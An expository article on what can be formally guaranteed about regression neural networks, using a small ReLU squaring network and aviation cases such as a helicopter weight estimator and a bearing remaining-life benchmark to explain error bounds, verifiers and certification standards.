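# What can be guaranteed about a neural network's output: the limits of theory and formal verification for regression models

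## Regression networks and the kinds of guarantee

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. A regression network outputs one or more real numbers, such as the remaining lifetime of a bearing, the stress in a beam, or the angle of a steering wheel, whereas a classifier picks one label from a finite list. Where a wrong number could injure someone, good results on past data are weak evidence of safety, because the next input will usually be one that nobody has tried. A mathematical guarantee, which is a proved statement about the output on inputs beyond the tested ones, can provide stronger evidence. Guarantees vary widely in strength, and two with similar names can mean different things.

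### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function g. The layer turns its input x into g(Ax + b), which becomes the next layer's input. A ReLU network uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer of a regression network usually has no activation function, so the output can take any real value.

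The following network has one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)

The network should approximate x² for x between 0 and 1. The function a network should approximate is called its reference function. Below 0.5 only the first ReLU is active, and f(x) = 0.5x. Above 0.5 both are active, and f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5. The graph is therefore two straight segments that meet the parabola at 0, 0.5 and 1 and lie above it everywhere else on [0, 1]. The gap is x(0.5 − x) on the left half and (x − 0.5)(1 − x) on the right half. It is largest at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, where it equals 0.0625.

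This squaring network is the smallest useful member of a family that Yarotsky constructed in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016). Member m joins 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points of the parabola with straight lines, and its largest error is 2^(−2m−2). For m = 1, there are three points and the largest error is 0.0625. Each increase of m by one divides the error by four.

The squaring network has seven weights and biases, counting those that are zero, and anyone can see from them what it does. This quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. Bollig prints two networks with identical wiring, each with two inputs and three hidden units. The first has only the weights 0, 1 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), all close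 to the maximum, but 107.9 for (100, 0).

### Training error and test error

A network is trained on examples, each pairing an input with its correct output. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the training error, typically the average squared gap between the network's output and the correct value over those examples. The user cares about the expected squared gap on new inputs. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference between the trained network and the best possible predictor into three parts. Approximation error arises because no network of the chosen size matches the target exactly. Statistical error arises because the number of examples is finite, and optimisation error arises because the algorithm may stop short of the best fit. Yarotsky's result bounds only the approximation error, so it proves that good weights exist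 but does not guarantee that training will find them.

A network with a higher training error can be more accurate overall, as the squaring network shows. If the training examples are the points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the network fits all three and has zero training error, but it is wrong at every other input between 0 and 1. Lowering its output by 1/32 everywhere, which requires changing only one bias, makes it miss all three examples by about 0.031. Yet its largest error on the interval halves, from 0.0625 to about 0.031, and its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 0.046 to 0.021 for inputs spread evenly over the interval.

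Engineers therefore set some examples aside and compute a test error on them after training. This is a fairer measure, but it is still an estimate from a sample. For example, the original squaring network is off by exactly 0.04 at each of the test points 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which is less than both its true root-mean-square error and its true maximum error.

### Four questions about one output

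A guarantee for a regression network may answer any of four questions, and the squaring network has a definite answer to each.

| Question | Answer for the squaring network on [0, 1] | What one must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output within limits? | f(x) always lies between 0 and 1 | The limits |
| Does the output change little when the input does? | Moving x by at most 0.1 moves f(x) by at most 0.15 | A size for the input change and a tolerance for the output change |
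| Is the output right on average? | The root-mean-square gap to x² is about 0.046 for evenly spread inputs | True values and a distribution of inputs |
| Is the output right everywhere? | The gap to x² never exceeds 0.0625 | The reference function on the whole region |

The property in the second row, applied around a given point, is local stability. Limits and stability are largely unrelated to accuracy. A network that always outputs 0.5 stays within the limits and is perfectly stable, but it is wrong by 0.5 at both ends of the interval.

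Accuracy can be measured by mean error or uniform error. Mean error is the expected gap between network and truth when inputs come from a given distribution; root-mean-square error is a common form. Uniform error is the largest gap anywhere in a given region. A bound on the uniform error is also a bound on the mean error, whatever the distribution on that region, and Jiao and colleagues use this fact to turn approximation theorems into statements about average squared error. However, a small mean error does not guarantee a small uniform error. For example, three more ReLU units can add a triangular spike of height 1 and base width 0.0001, centred at x = 0.25, to the squaring network. The spike raises the root-mean-square error only from 0.0456 to 0.0461, but it raises the uniform error to 1.0625 and the output at its tip to 1.125, which is outside the limits. A test on a thousand inputs drawn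 uniformly at random from the interval would miss the spike about nine times in ten.

A small mean error limits how often large errors occur. If the root-mean-square error is r, the share of inputs with an error above t cannot exceed (r/t)², so the spiked network is wrong by more than 0.5 on less than 1 percent of inputs. But the bound does not show where those inputs lie or how large their errors are.

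A bound on the uniform error is the most informative of the four answers, since it implies versions of the other three. If the gap never exceeds e, the output goes at most e beyond the range of the reference function, and between any two inputs it changes by at most 2e more than the reference function does. As the last column of the table shows, this bound requires knowing the correct value at every input in the region, which is easy for x² but infeasible for the remaining lifetime of a particular bearing.

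### Which inputs, and which function

The four questions involve choices that the wording of a guarantee can hide. One is whether the guarantee holds for every input in a region or only for most inputs drawn from a distribution. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that worst-case guarantees cover even the most extreme inputs but are hard to obtain for large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, according to the report, but they can miss rare events and they assume an input distribution that may not hold in practice. Some guarantees also involve a second kind of probability, which comes from the sample used to calculate them. For example, "With 95 percent confidence, the mean error is below 0.05" allows for an unlucky sample but doesn't guarantee anything about the next single output.

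The region or distribution matters just as much, so an error bound has to state which one it applies to. On [0, 1] the squaring network has a uniform error of 0.0625. On [0, 2] the error rises to 1.5, because the network outputs 2.5 at 2, where the correct value is 4. It outputs 0 for every negative input. Mean error also changes with the distribution. For inputs spread evenly over [1, 2], the same network has a root-mean-square error of 0.73, sixteen times the value on [0, 1].

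Regions can also be very small, and many proofs cover only the neighbourhood of one chosen input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the example of a benchmark with one classifier and 100 input images, each with its own allowed disturbance. Proofs for all 100 images would still not cover the inputs between these neighbourhoods.

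Guarantees also differ in what they cover. A proof may concern the mathematical function f, computed with exact real numbers, or the deployed network, which hardware computes with rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat these as two separate verification problems, and a proof about the exact function does not automatically carry over to the deployed network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that many existing tools still reason about the exact function.

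Even without rounding, a guarantee can involve a different model from the one that makes the predictions. Randomised smoothing replaces a network with a smoothed model, which averages the network's outputs over randomly disturbed copies of the input. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, point out that earlier certificates for this technique kept the smoothed output close to the original network's output, although the smoothed model makes the predictions. Their own certificate limits how far the smoothed output can move from its value at the undisturbed input.

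### Specifications and verifiers

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a pre-condition on the input and a post-condition on the output. For the squaring network, one specification is "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1". "The output should be accurate" is too imprecise to be one. A certificate is a proof that a given network meets a given specification, or a proven bound.

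A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a specification or to find an input that violates it. In practice, the user describes the violation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether any input that meets a given condition produces an output that meets an unsafe condition. To check the upper limit of the squaring network, the user asks for an x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and f(x) > 1. No such x exists, so the limit holds. For the spiked network, x = 0.25 is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. A proof that no counterexample exists cannot be checked as quickly, so its reliability depends on the program that produced it.

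A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues mention an opposite case, a program that searches for counterexamples and reports the property as true if it finds none. They define a complete verifier as one that accepts every true property, so this program counts as complete. It is not sound, and with a thousand random trials it would usually pass the spiked network.

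A safety argument needs a sound verifier, because an unsound one may certify something false. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove something true, which only wastes effort. Completeness is attainable in principle for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any question about them that uses only linear inequalities and logical connectives. This result does not cover the property "within 0.0625 of x²", since x² is not linear. A complete verifier is also guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition in which every problem has a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time gives its user no answer.

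A sound proof establishes only the property that was specified. A proof that the squaring network's output stays between −10 and 10 does not show that the output is close to the square of the input.

### Why a class label makes the job easier

For most tasks nobody can write a full specification of correctness. Bollig notes that if someone could define mathematically which pictures show a dog, a network for classifying animals would probably be unnecessary. A classifier can still be checked without a full specification, by testing whether its label stays the same under small disturbances of an input. The check requires only a limit on the size of the disturbance, with no tolerance on the output and no true labels for the disturbed inputs. If the network passes, its label for the original input is right, and the true label does not change within that limit, then the network is also right for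 every disturbed input.

Requiring the output to stay the same works for a classifier's label but is too strict for a real-valued output. The squaring network would fail this requirement at every point, because any change to x within [0, 1] changes its output. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), a paper on ensembles of decision trees, defines a classifier as robust at an input if its label is constant within a distance ε. For a regression model, it allows the output to change by at most δ within that distance. Zhang and Frank (2026) use a condition of the same form for neural networks, and they still describe the certification of regression models as less explored than that of classifiers. In *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, Blum and Nguyen (2026) meet the same obstacle in learning from partly corrupted data. They argue that certifying one exact real number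 is practically impossible, so they certify a range.

The right tolerance δ depends on how steep the true function is, so a single value for the whole interval is too strict in some places or too loose in others. If x varies by up to 0.1 around 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the squaring network fails because its output moves by up to 0.15. But x² moves by up to 0.16 over the same inputs, so a perfect network would also fail. Around 0.25, both the squaring network and a perfect one pass.

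The link to correctness is also weaker. At x = 0.5 the squaring network is exactly right, and within 0.1 of that point its output changes by at most 0.15. These facts alone don't bound the error nearby, because the true value may change as well. If we also know that x² changes by at most 0.11 there, the error can be at most 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.26. The actual maximum error is 0.04. A stability proof for a regression network therefore bounds the error only when combined with outside knowledge of the true function, and even then the bound can be several times too large. The right δ also can't be determined from the network or its training data. For a steering angle, it depends on things like the width of the lane and the speed of the car.

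## What safety standards ask for

In regulated industries, a safety process starts with the harm a failure could cause and derives numbers from it, such as the tolerance for a steering angle.

### How conventional software wins approval

In civil aviation, engineers list the ways an aircraft function can fail, grade each failure by its worst credible effect, and set a maximum probability for it. A failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. For a failure that would destroy a large aeroplane, the limit is once in a billion hours. They then divide each limit among the parts of the system, usually with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole.

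Software gets no share of this budget. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Software doesn't wear out. It gives a wrong answer whenever it receives a certain input, because someone made a mistake in the requirements or the code. DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software (ED-12C in Europe), therefore focuses on finding and correcting such mistakes, and requires more effort where the consequences are worse. Its levels run from E, for software with no effect on safety, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The number of objectives rises from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. Developers write requirements, refine them, trace each one to the code, test the code against them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

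IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, takes the same approach. At the highest of its four integrity levels, a safety function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers compare the calculated rate of random hardware failures with that limit, but for software the standard prescribes development techniques, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

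### Why a trained network does not fit

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network's intended behaviour emerges from training data and that engineers cannot trace any individual weight back to a requirement. They work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier, so they have to get helicopters and avionics approved.

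Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because a single test can run all of a network's code. In the spiked squaring network, that test would almost certainly miss the spike. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that it is hard to show good performance outside the training data, and that differences can arise when a model moves from a training computer to an aircraft's processor.

### How far testing can go

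If the development process gives too little assurance, one could try to measure the failure rate directly. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were above 3/n, that chance would be below e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So n trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 3/n on p. The same rule works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

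| Effect of failure (large aeroplanes) | Maximum rate per flight hour | DO-178C level | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion |

A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take about 340 years to log three billion hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would restart the count. The rule also assumes that test conditions match those in service and that someone can recognise a failure. For a regression network, recognising a failure requires knowing the true value and how much error is acceptable.

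Testing alone can therefore support the top row of the table and perhaps, with fleet records, the second. Regulators have been similarly cautious. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. The US Federal Aviation Administration began at level D. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a method of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation.

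### What the newer documents ask

EASA substitutes learning assurance for tracing requirements to code. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) defines this as planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as specified, generalises and is robust enough. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the W-shaped process for doing this. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through verification. Learning assurance adds a second V for preparing data, training the model and checking the result, before engineers implement the model on the target computer.

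The concept paper breaks this process into numbered objectives. EASA asks the applicant to capture safety requirements for the component, including those for monitoring its operating conditions and detecting unusual inputs (DA-02), and to set standards for the completeness and representativeness of the data (DA-04). For the model itself, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the applicant must choose performance metrics and check them on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05), provide quantifiable generalisation bounds (LM-04), and show that moving the model to its final platform does not degrade it (LM-06). Robustness covers small disturbances of the input, which are the subject of local stability, as well as adverse or abnormal conditions. The applicant proposes the metrics and thresholds.

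Many of these objectives refer to the operational design domain, the set of operating conditions for which a product is approved. Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the domain's parameters. EASA notes that their ranges can be narrower than the surrounding system's, for example to exclude weather in which the model performs badly. One parameter's range may also depend on another's value. But an input within the permitted ranges can still be unlike the training data. According to Cima and colleagues, performance guarantees also require inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. For example, a helicopter that always takes off from high mountains may stay inside the domain, but an average error measured on a mixed fleet may not apply to it.

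Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law but much less specific. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must declare the accuracy metrics. The article sets no threshold and leaves open whether accuracy means an average or a limit on every output. It applies to aircraft indirectly, through aviation rules that must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA drafted its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the chapter that contains Article 15, and is basing that rulemaking on Issue 2 of the concept paper.

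Three ISO documents cover other industries and methods, and none is binding in itself. Under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, manufacturers should address dangerous behaviour caused by insufficient outputs as well as by faults. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, contains no requirements. It distinguishes AI technology that existing safety standards can handle from technology that needs extra methods and technology for which no such methods suffice. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess a network's robustness with formal methods, which may give an applicant mathematical evidence where a standard requires only "sufficient" robustness.

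### Where the documents stand

The most detailed standard for aviation, ED-324, is not finished. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is developing it with the American engineering society SAE International, which will publish it as ARP6983. The draft went out for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's web page, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

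EASA's second proposal, which should adapt the general requirements of NPA 2025-07 to individual areas of aviation, is also late, or soon will be. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would come in 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described it as still to come, and EASA's account of its AI work for a conference that month listed only the first proposal (EASA, 2026).

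| Document | Kind | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Proposed June 2026; comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules | Published November 2025; EASA's replies to comments pending in September 2026 |
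| EASA's second proposal | Planned draft rules | Unpublished in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Unpublished in late October 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Published 2023 |

The earlier AI Act date applies to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and border control, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment in force since July 2026 set both dates. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) reported during the negotiations that Parliament and Council both preferred fixed dates to the conditional start the Commission had proposed.

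### From a failure rate to a model requirement

Pai expects regulators to set a numerical failure target for networks, which they have never done for software. A fixed network always returns the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic. It still has a failure probability because inputs occur with certain frequencies. This is the total probability of the inputs on which the network is wrong.

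Pai's worked example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft, taxiing at an airport, approaches a "No Entry" sign. A missed warning counts as minor, because the pilot is also looking out, and the fault tree leaves the sign detector a failure probability of at most 0.0002 per taxi operation. The detector examines 12 camera images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them show one. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability q, the probability of failure is

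P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(12−k), summed over k from 7 to 12.

The formula equals 0.0002 at q ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at q = 0.1, where the formula gives about 0.00005. The network may therefore miss one sign in ten, which is an easy requirement, even though the target for the whole system is demanding.

The requirement per image depends heavily on the assumption that misses in successive images are independent. Suppose one sign in ten is faded, and the network misses faded signs in every image but detects all others. It misses the sign in 10 percent of images, which meets the requirement, but the system fails at one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent, but considers the assumption acceptable for setting the requirement, provided that engineers verify the finished system with realistic,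 dependent data. That is reasonable only if they also test the original target of 0.0002 directly, since meeting the requirement per image does not guarantee it. By the 3/n rule, this would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no missed warning.

The calculation also assumes that the fault tree is right and that the distribution of inputs stays the same in service. It needs a clear definition of "wrong", which for a regression network requires a tolerance. Pai leaves regression to future work.

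### A helicopter that estimates its own weight

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) takes a regression network through the process in EASA's concept paper and the ED-324 draft. Helicopters have no weight sensor, so operators use a deliberately pessimistic sum of empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and calculations of how long parts will last. The network computes the weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 time steps during take-off, which gives 350 inputs in total. Valot and colleagues assume that the safety assessment assigns the network level C.

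They conclude that no one can specify the correct output for a given input, because no known formula links flight parameters to weight. Instead, they specify statistics and some numerical properties of the software.

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error on test data below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 2,110 test samples | 1.9% |
| With at least 99% probability, mean error in service within 5% of the test value | 10,000 random resamplings of the test errors | At most 2.0%, against a limit of 3.15% |
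| For every input, a shift by the smallest representable step moves the output by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Samples of inputs | Met in 16-bit integer and 32-bit floating-point versions |
| For every input in range, all values inside the network stay in range | Proof by interval bound propagation | Met |
| Deployed network gives exactly the same output as the trained one | Test data on nine combinations of hardware, compiler and number format | Met by eight |

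The third requirement covers every input, but the evidence for it comes from samples. Valot and colleagues use them to calculate a 99 percent upper confidence bound, which is good evidence about similar inputs but does not rule out a rare input that breaks the limit. The sameness requirement has a similar gap. The ninth combination failed because its processor merged a multiplication and an addition into one step, which changed the rounding.

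Only the range requirement has a proof for all inputs. To make it possible, the designers replaced parts of the network whose values could grow without limit with functions that cap those values. The proof rules out numerical overflow but does not show that the estimates are accurate. The last layer also clips the output to between the helicopter's empty weight and its maximum take-off weight. An overloaded helicopter would therefore get an estimate no higher than the permitted maximum, and the range requirement would still hold.

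The accuracy requirement limits only the mean error, to 3 percent of the maximum weight, so it would allow an error of 10 percent on up to 30 percent of take-offs. The real share is probably far smaller, but no requirement limits it. Valot and colleagues do not derive the 3 percent from a permitted failure rate, and their test set is too small to confirm a strict one. Even if all 2,110 samples were independent and none contained a dangerous error, the 3/n rule would bound the probability of such an error only at about one in 700 take-offs. The limit for a major failure, given in the table above, is one in 100,000 flight hours.

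The system around the network has to reject unsuitable inputs. One component applies fixed rules to the flight parameters and marks the estimate as invalid outside the operational design domain. A separate learned model looks for inputs unlike the training data, to check one of the main assumptions behind the design's error statistics. This model uses unsupervised learning, which Valot and colleagues note is currently outside the scope of the draft standard ED-324.

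### The guarantees as statements

The standards and the two examples involve eight guarantees. Below, f is the trained network, D is its operational design domain, and y(x) is the correct value for input x.

- For every x in D, f(x) differs from y(x) by at most a tolerance t. This bound on the uniform error comes closest to the aim of conventional software verification.
- For every x in D, the output and all intermediate values stay within stated limits.
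- For every x in D and every x′ within a distance ε of x, f(x′) differs from f(x) by at most δ.
- For every disturbance in a stated set, such as sensor noise up to a given size, the network still meets its performance requirement.
- With a stated confidence over the choice of test sample, the mean error for inputs from the operating distribution is below a threshold.
- For inputs as they occur in service, the probability per hour of an error above t is below the network's share of the failure budget.
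- For every input outside D, the system marks the output as invalid.
- For every x in D, the deployed network returns the same value as f.

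## Stating correct behaviour for a real-valued output

Nobody can supply the correct value y(x) for every helicopter or bearing, so engineers specify properties that a correct network should have and that a verifier can check without knowing y.

### Properties of the output

The table lists the main types for a network f and an input region X.

| Property | Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
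| Output range | For every x in X, l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | Where between l and u the output lies |
| Local stability, absolute tolerance | For every x′ within ε of a given x, f(x′) differs from f(x) by at most δ | Whether f(x) is right, and what happens farther away than ε |
| Local stability, relative tolerance | The same, but the limit is a fixed percentage of f(x) | The same |
| Monotonicity | For all x and x′ in X, if x′ is larger in one chosen input and equal in the others, f(x′) ≥ f(x) | How much the output rises |
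| If-then rule | If each input lies in its stated interval, c ≤ f(x) ≤ d | Inputs that no rule covers, and where between c and d the output lies |
| Relation between two runs | If x and x′ stand in a stated relation, so do f(x) and f(x′) | Errors that both runs share |

An output range often comes from physics or geometry. For example, remaining life cannot be negative, and a steering angle cannot exceed what the mechanism allows.

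Monotonicity usually makes sense for only some of the inputs, and the output should fall as some of them increase. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lists this partial monotonicity and local stability as requirements for surrogate models, which are networks that stand in for a slow simulation or a large table. For example, a predicted braking distance should never get shorter when the speed rises and everything else stays the same.

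Monotonicity relates two runs of one network, as do other useful properties. In Bollig's example, a network predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of a group of people, and listing the same people in a different order must not change the prediction. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) also describes ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most ε for the same input. An engineer could use it to show that a compressed network can replace the original, although both may be wrong in the same way.

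Local stability is easier to check than most comparisons of two runs. The point x is known, so the verifier computes f(x) once and then searches for a single bad x′. If the property must hold for any two nearby inputs in a region, both can vary, and the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. This takes more work, but it also covers the inputs between the chosen points. For example, local checks at 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 with ε = 0.01 would find the spiked squaring network exactly as stable as the original, because the spike at 0.25 lies between two neighbourhoods. A check of the whole interval would find that the output jumps by about 1 when x moves by 0.00005.

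### A constant function passes most of these checks

A network that predicts 500 hours of remaining life for every bearing always stays within a permitted range of 0 to 1,000 hours. Its output is constant, so it is perfectly stable. It also satisfies monotonicity, which requires only that the estimate never rise as wear increases. Yet the network is useless, because it gives a bearing that is about to fail the same estimate as a new one.

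Requiring the estimate to fall strictly as wear increases hardly helps, because a network whose estimate falls by one second over a bearing's whole life would pass. Requiring a minimum rate of decline would exclude that network, but choosing the rate requires knowing how fast bearings wear out.

If-then rules can exclude constant outputs if their input intervals are narrow enough. Two true rules about x² are "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, the output lies between 0 and 0.25" and "if 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, it lies between 0.25 and 1". The constant 0.25 satisfies both. With four equal slices, the first rule allows at most 0.0625 and the last requires at least 0.5625, so every constant fails. With a hundred equal slices, any network that passes must be within 0.02 of x² everywhere. Rules this fine amount to a table of the true function, and such a table is available for only some tasks. One is predicting where a record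 sits in a database, which is done by a network called a learned index. The correct positions are known, and Ladner and colleagues describe a specification that limits the prediction error by pairing input intervals with output intervals.

A physical law can also rule out constant predictions, and it doesn't require the right answer. In another competition benchmark, a network predicts how to run an electricity grid for a given demand. The verifier checks whether the prediction can violate the grid's constraints, such as the balance of power flows at each node, by more than a set tolerance. A constant prediction fails once the demand at a node varies by more than twice the tolerance. However, a prediction can satisfy every constraint and still be needlessly expensive.

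Range, stability and monotonicity are therefore at best necessary conditions for correctness, and only when the true function has the property and the network is required to match it exactly. If the true function never decreases as its input increases, a network within e of it can still decrease by up to 2e between two inputs. A verifier checking monotonicity would then reject a network that is accurate enough for its job.

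Such properties are still worth checking because they exclude particular failures that engineers worry about and ordinary tests can miss, such as a negative lifetime, an estimate that rises with wear, or a large jump caused by sensor noise. A handful of test points would expose the constant 0.5 as a poor approximation of x² on [0, 1], where its root-mean-square error is 0.34. The spiked network usually passes a test on a thousand random points but fails formal verification of its output range. Tests and proofs of properties thus catch different faults, so a developer needs both.

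A network can pass both kinds of check and still be wrong. On [0, 2], the output of the original squaring network stays between 0 and 4, increases with x, and changes by at most 0.15 when x changes by 0.1. The network also looks accurate if all the test data come from [0, 1]. But at x = 2 its output is wrong by 1.5.

### The remaining life of a bearing

Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, has made the best-documented attempt to apply these properties to a regression network in aviation. Its network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, so that an airline can replace parts when they need replacing rather than on a fixed schedule. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the regulator's joint project with Collins, the estimates support maintenance on the ground.

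The input is a window of sensor measurements taken at successive times. Collins published three versions of the network, which differ in input size and in their number of filters (small sets of weights that a network slides along its input). All three use ReLU and were trained on the same recordings of components wearing out in flight. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) describe stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, which restrict how the estimator behaves without defining the number it should return.

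Collins wrote three types of property for these networks:

- **Stability.** Starting from a randomly chosen test point, between 2 and 16 of the input values change by up to a set percentage, which ranges from 5 to 40. The estimate must stay close to its original value. The competition calls this robustness, a word that Collins Aerospace (2023) uses for behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain.
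- **Monotonicity.** Input values shift in one direction from a test point, by 5 to 20 percent, and the estimate must move the right way.
- **If-then rules.** When the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range. These rules don't depend on a test point, and wider ranges make them harder to prove.

The requirements behind the first two types apply to all inputs. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced each requirement with a set of local properties at the points of the test dataset, which existing verifiers could handle. They left for future work how well the local properties represent the general requirements.

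The networks have been a competition benchmark since *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). By 2026 they were easy for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools settled all 62 instances, each of which pairs a network with one property. These tools proved the property in 45 instances and found counterexamples for the other 17. An eighth tool proved the same 45 but found no counterexamples.

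A maintenance engineer can rely on each of the 45 proofs, but only for one network, one condition and one set of inputs. Eight tools returned the same answers, so a bug in one tool is unlikely to explain them, although all eight could share an assumption such as exact arithmetic. The 17 refutations are equally reliable, but a counterexample reveals a dangerous fault only if a real bearing could produce those readings. A pattern in which 16 sensor values are each off by 40 percent in the worst direction may never occur.

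The share of instances refuted, 27 percent, is weak evidence of how often the estimator fails in service. Collins varied the size of the disturbances to give the tools problems of different difficulty, so the share depends on the sizes chosen. The stability and monotonicity proofs also don't show that any estimate is right. The network that always outputs 500 hours would pass all of those tests, including any that the real networks failed.

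The local results are mostly irrelevant to the bearing on the workbench, because its readings almost certainly lie outside the neighbourhoods in the benchmark. The engineer could learn more by running a verifier on the new readings, which is feasible on the ground, where a few minutes' delay does no harm. A proof would show that sensor errors up to a given size cannot move this estimate by more than δ, but not whether the bearing has 100 hours left or 1,000. Proving a well-chosen if-then rule could be more informative, for instance that the estimate is always below 50 hours when vibration exceeds a certain level. That rule would cover every bearing in the stated ranges, but an expert would have to confirm that such bearings are near the end of their life.

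### Where the tolerances come from

In a stability property, the size of the input change, ε, should reflect the accuracy of the sensors. The permitted output change, δ, depends on how people use the output. Suppose mechanics inspect a bearing every 100 flight hours. If noise can move the estimate by 10 hours, it will rarely change a decision. If δ is 300 hours, a network can pass even though noise turns an estimate of 50 hours into 350, and the airline may skip three inspections. But if δ is 1 hour, almost any useful network will fail, because a 5 percent change in vibration can be a real sign of wear that should change the estimate.

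The choice between absolute and relative tolerance also matters. A relative tolerance of 5 percent allows a change of 100 hours in an estimate of 2,000, but only 1 hour in an estimate of 20 and none in an estimate of zero. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) describes an Airbus model that predicts stress in aircraft parts. Structural experts chose an absolute tolerance for small outputs and a relative one for large outputs. Up to 45 percent of test points failed, which led the team to consider looser limits. Finding out whether the network or the tolerance is at fault requires checking how much the true stress changes under the same disturbances.

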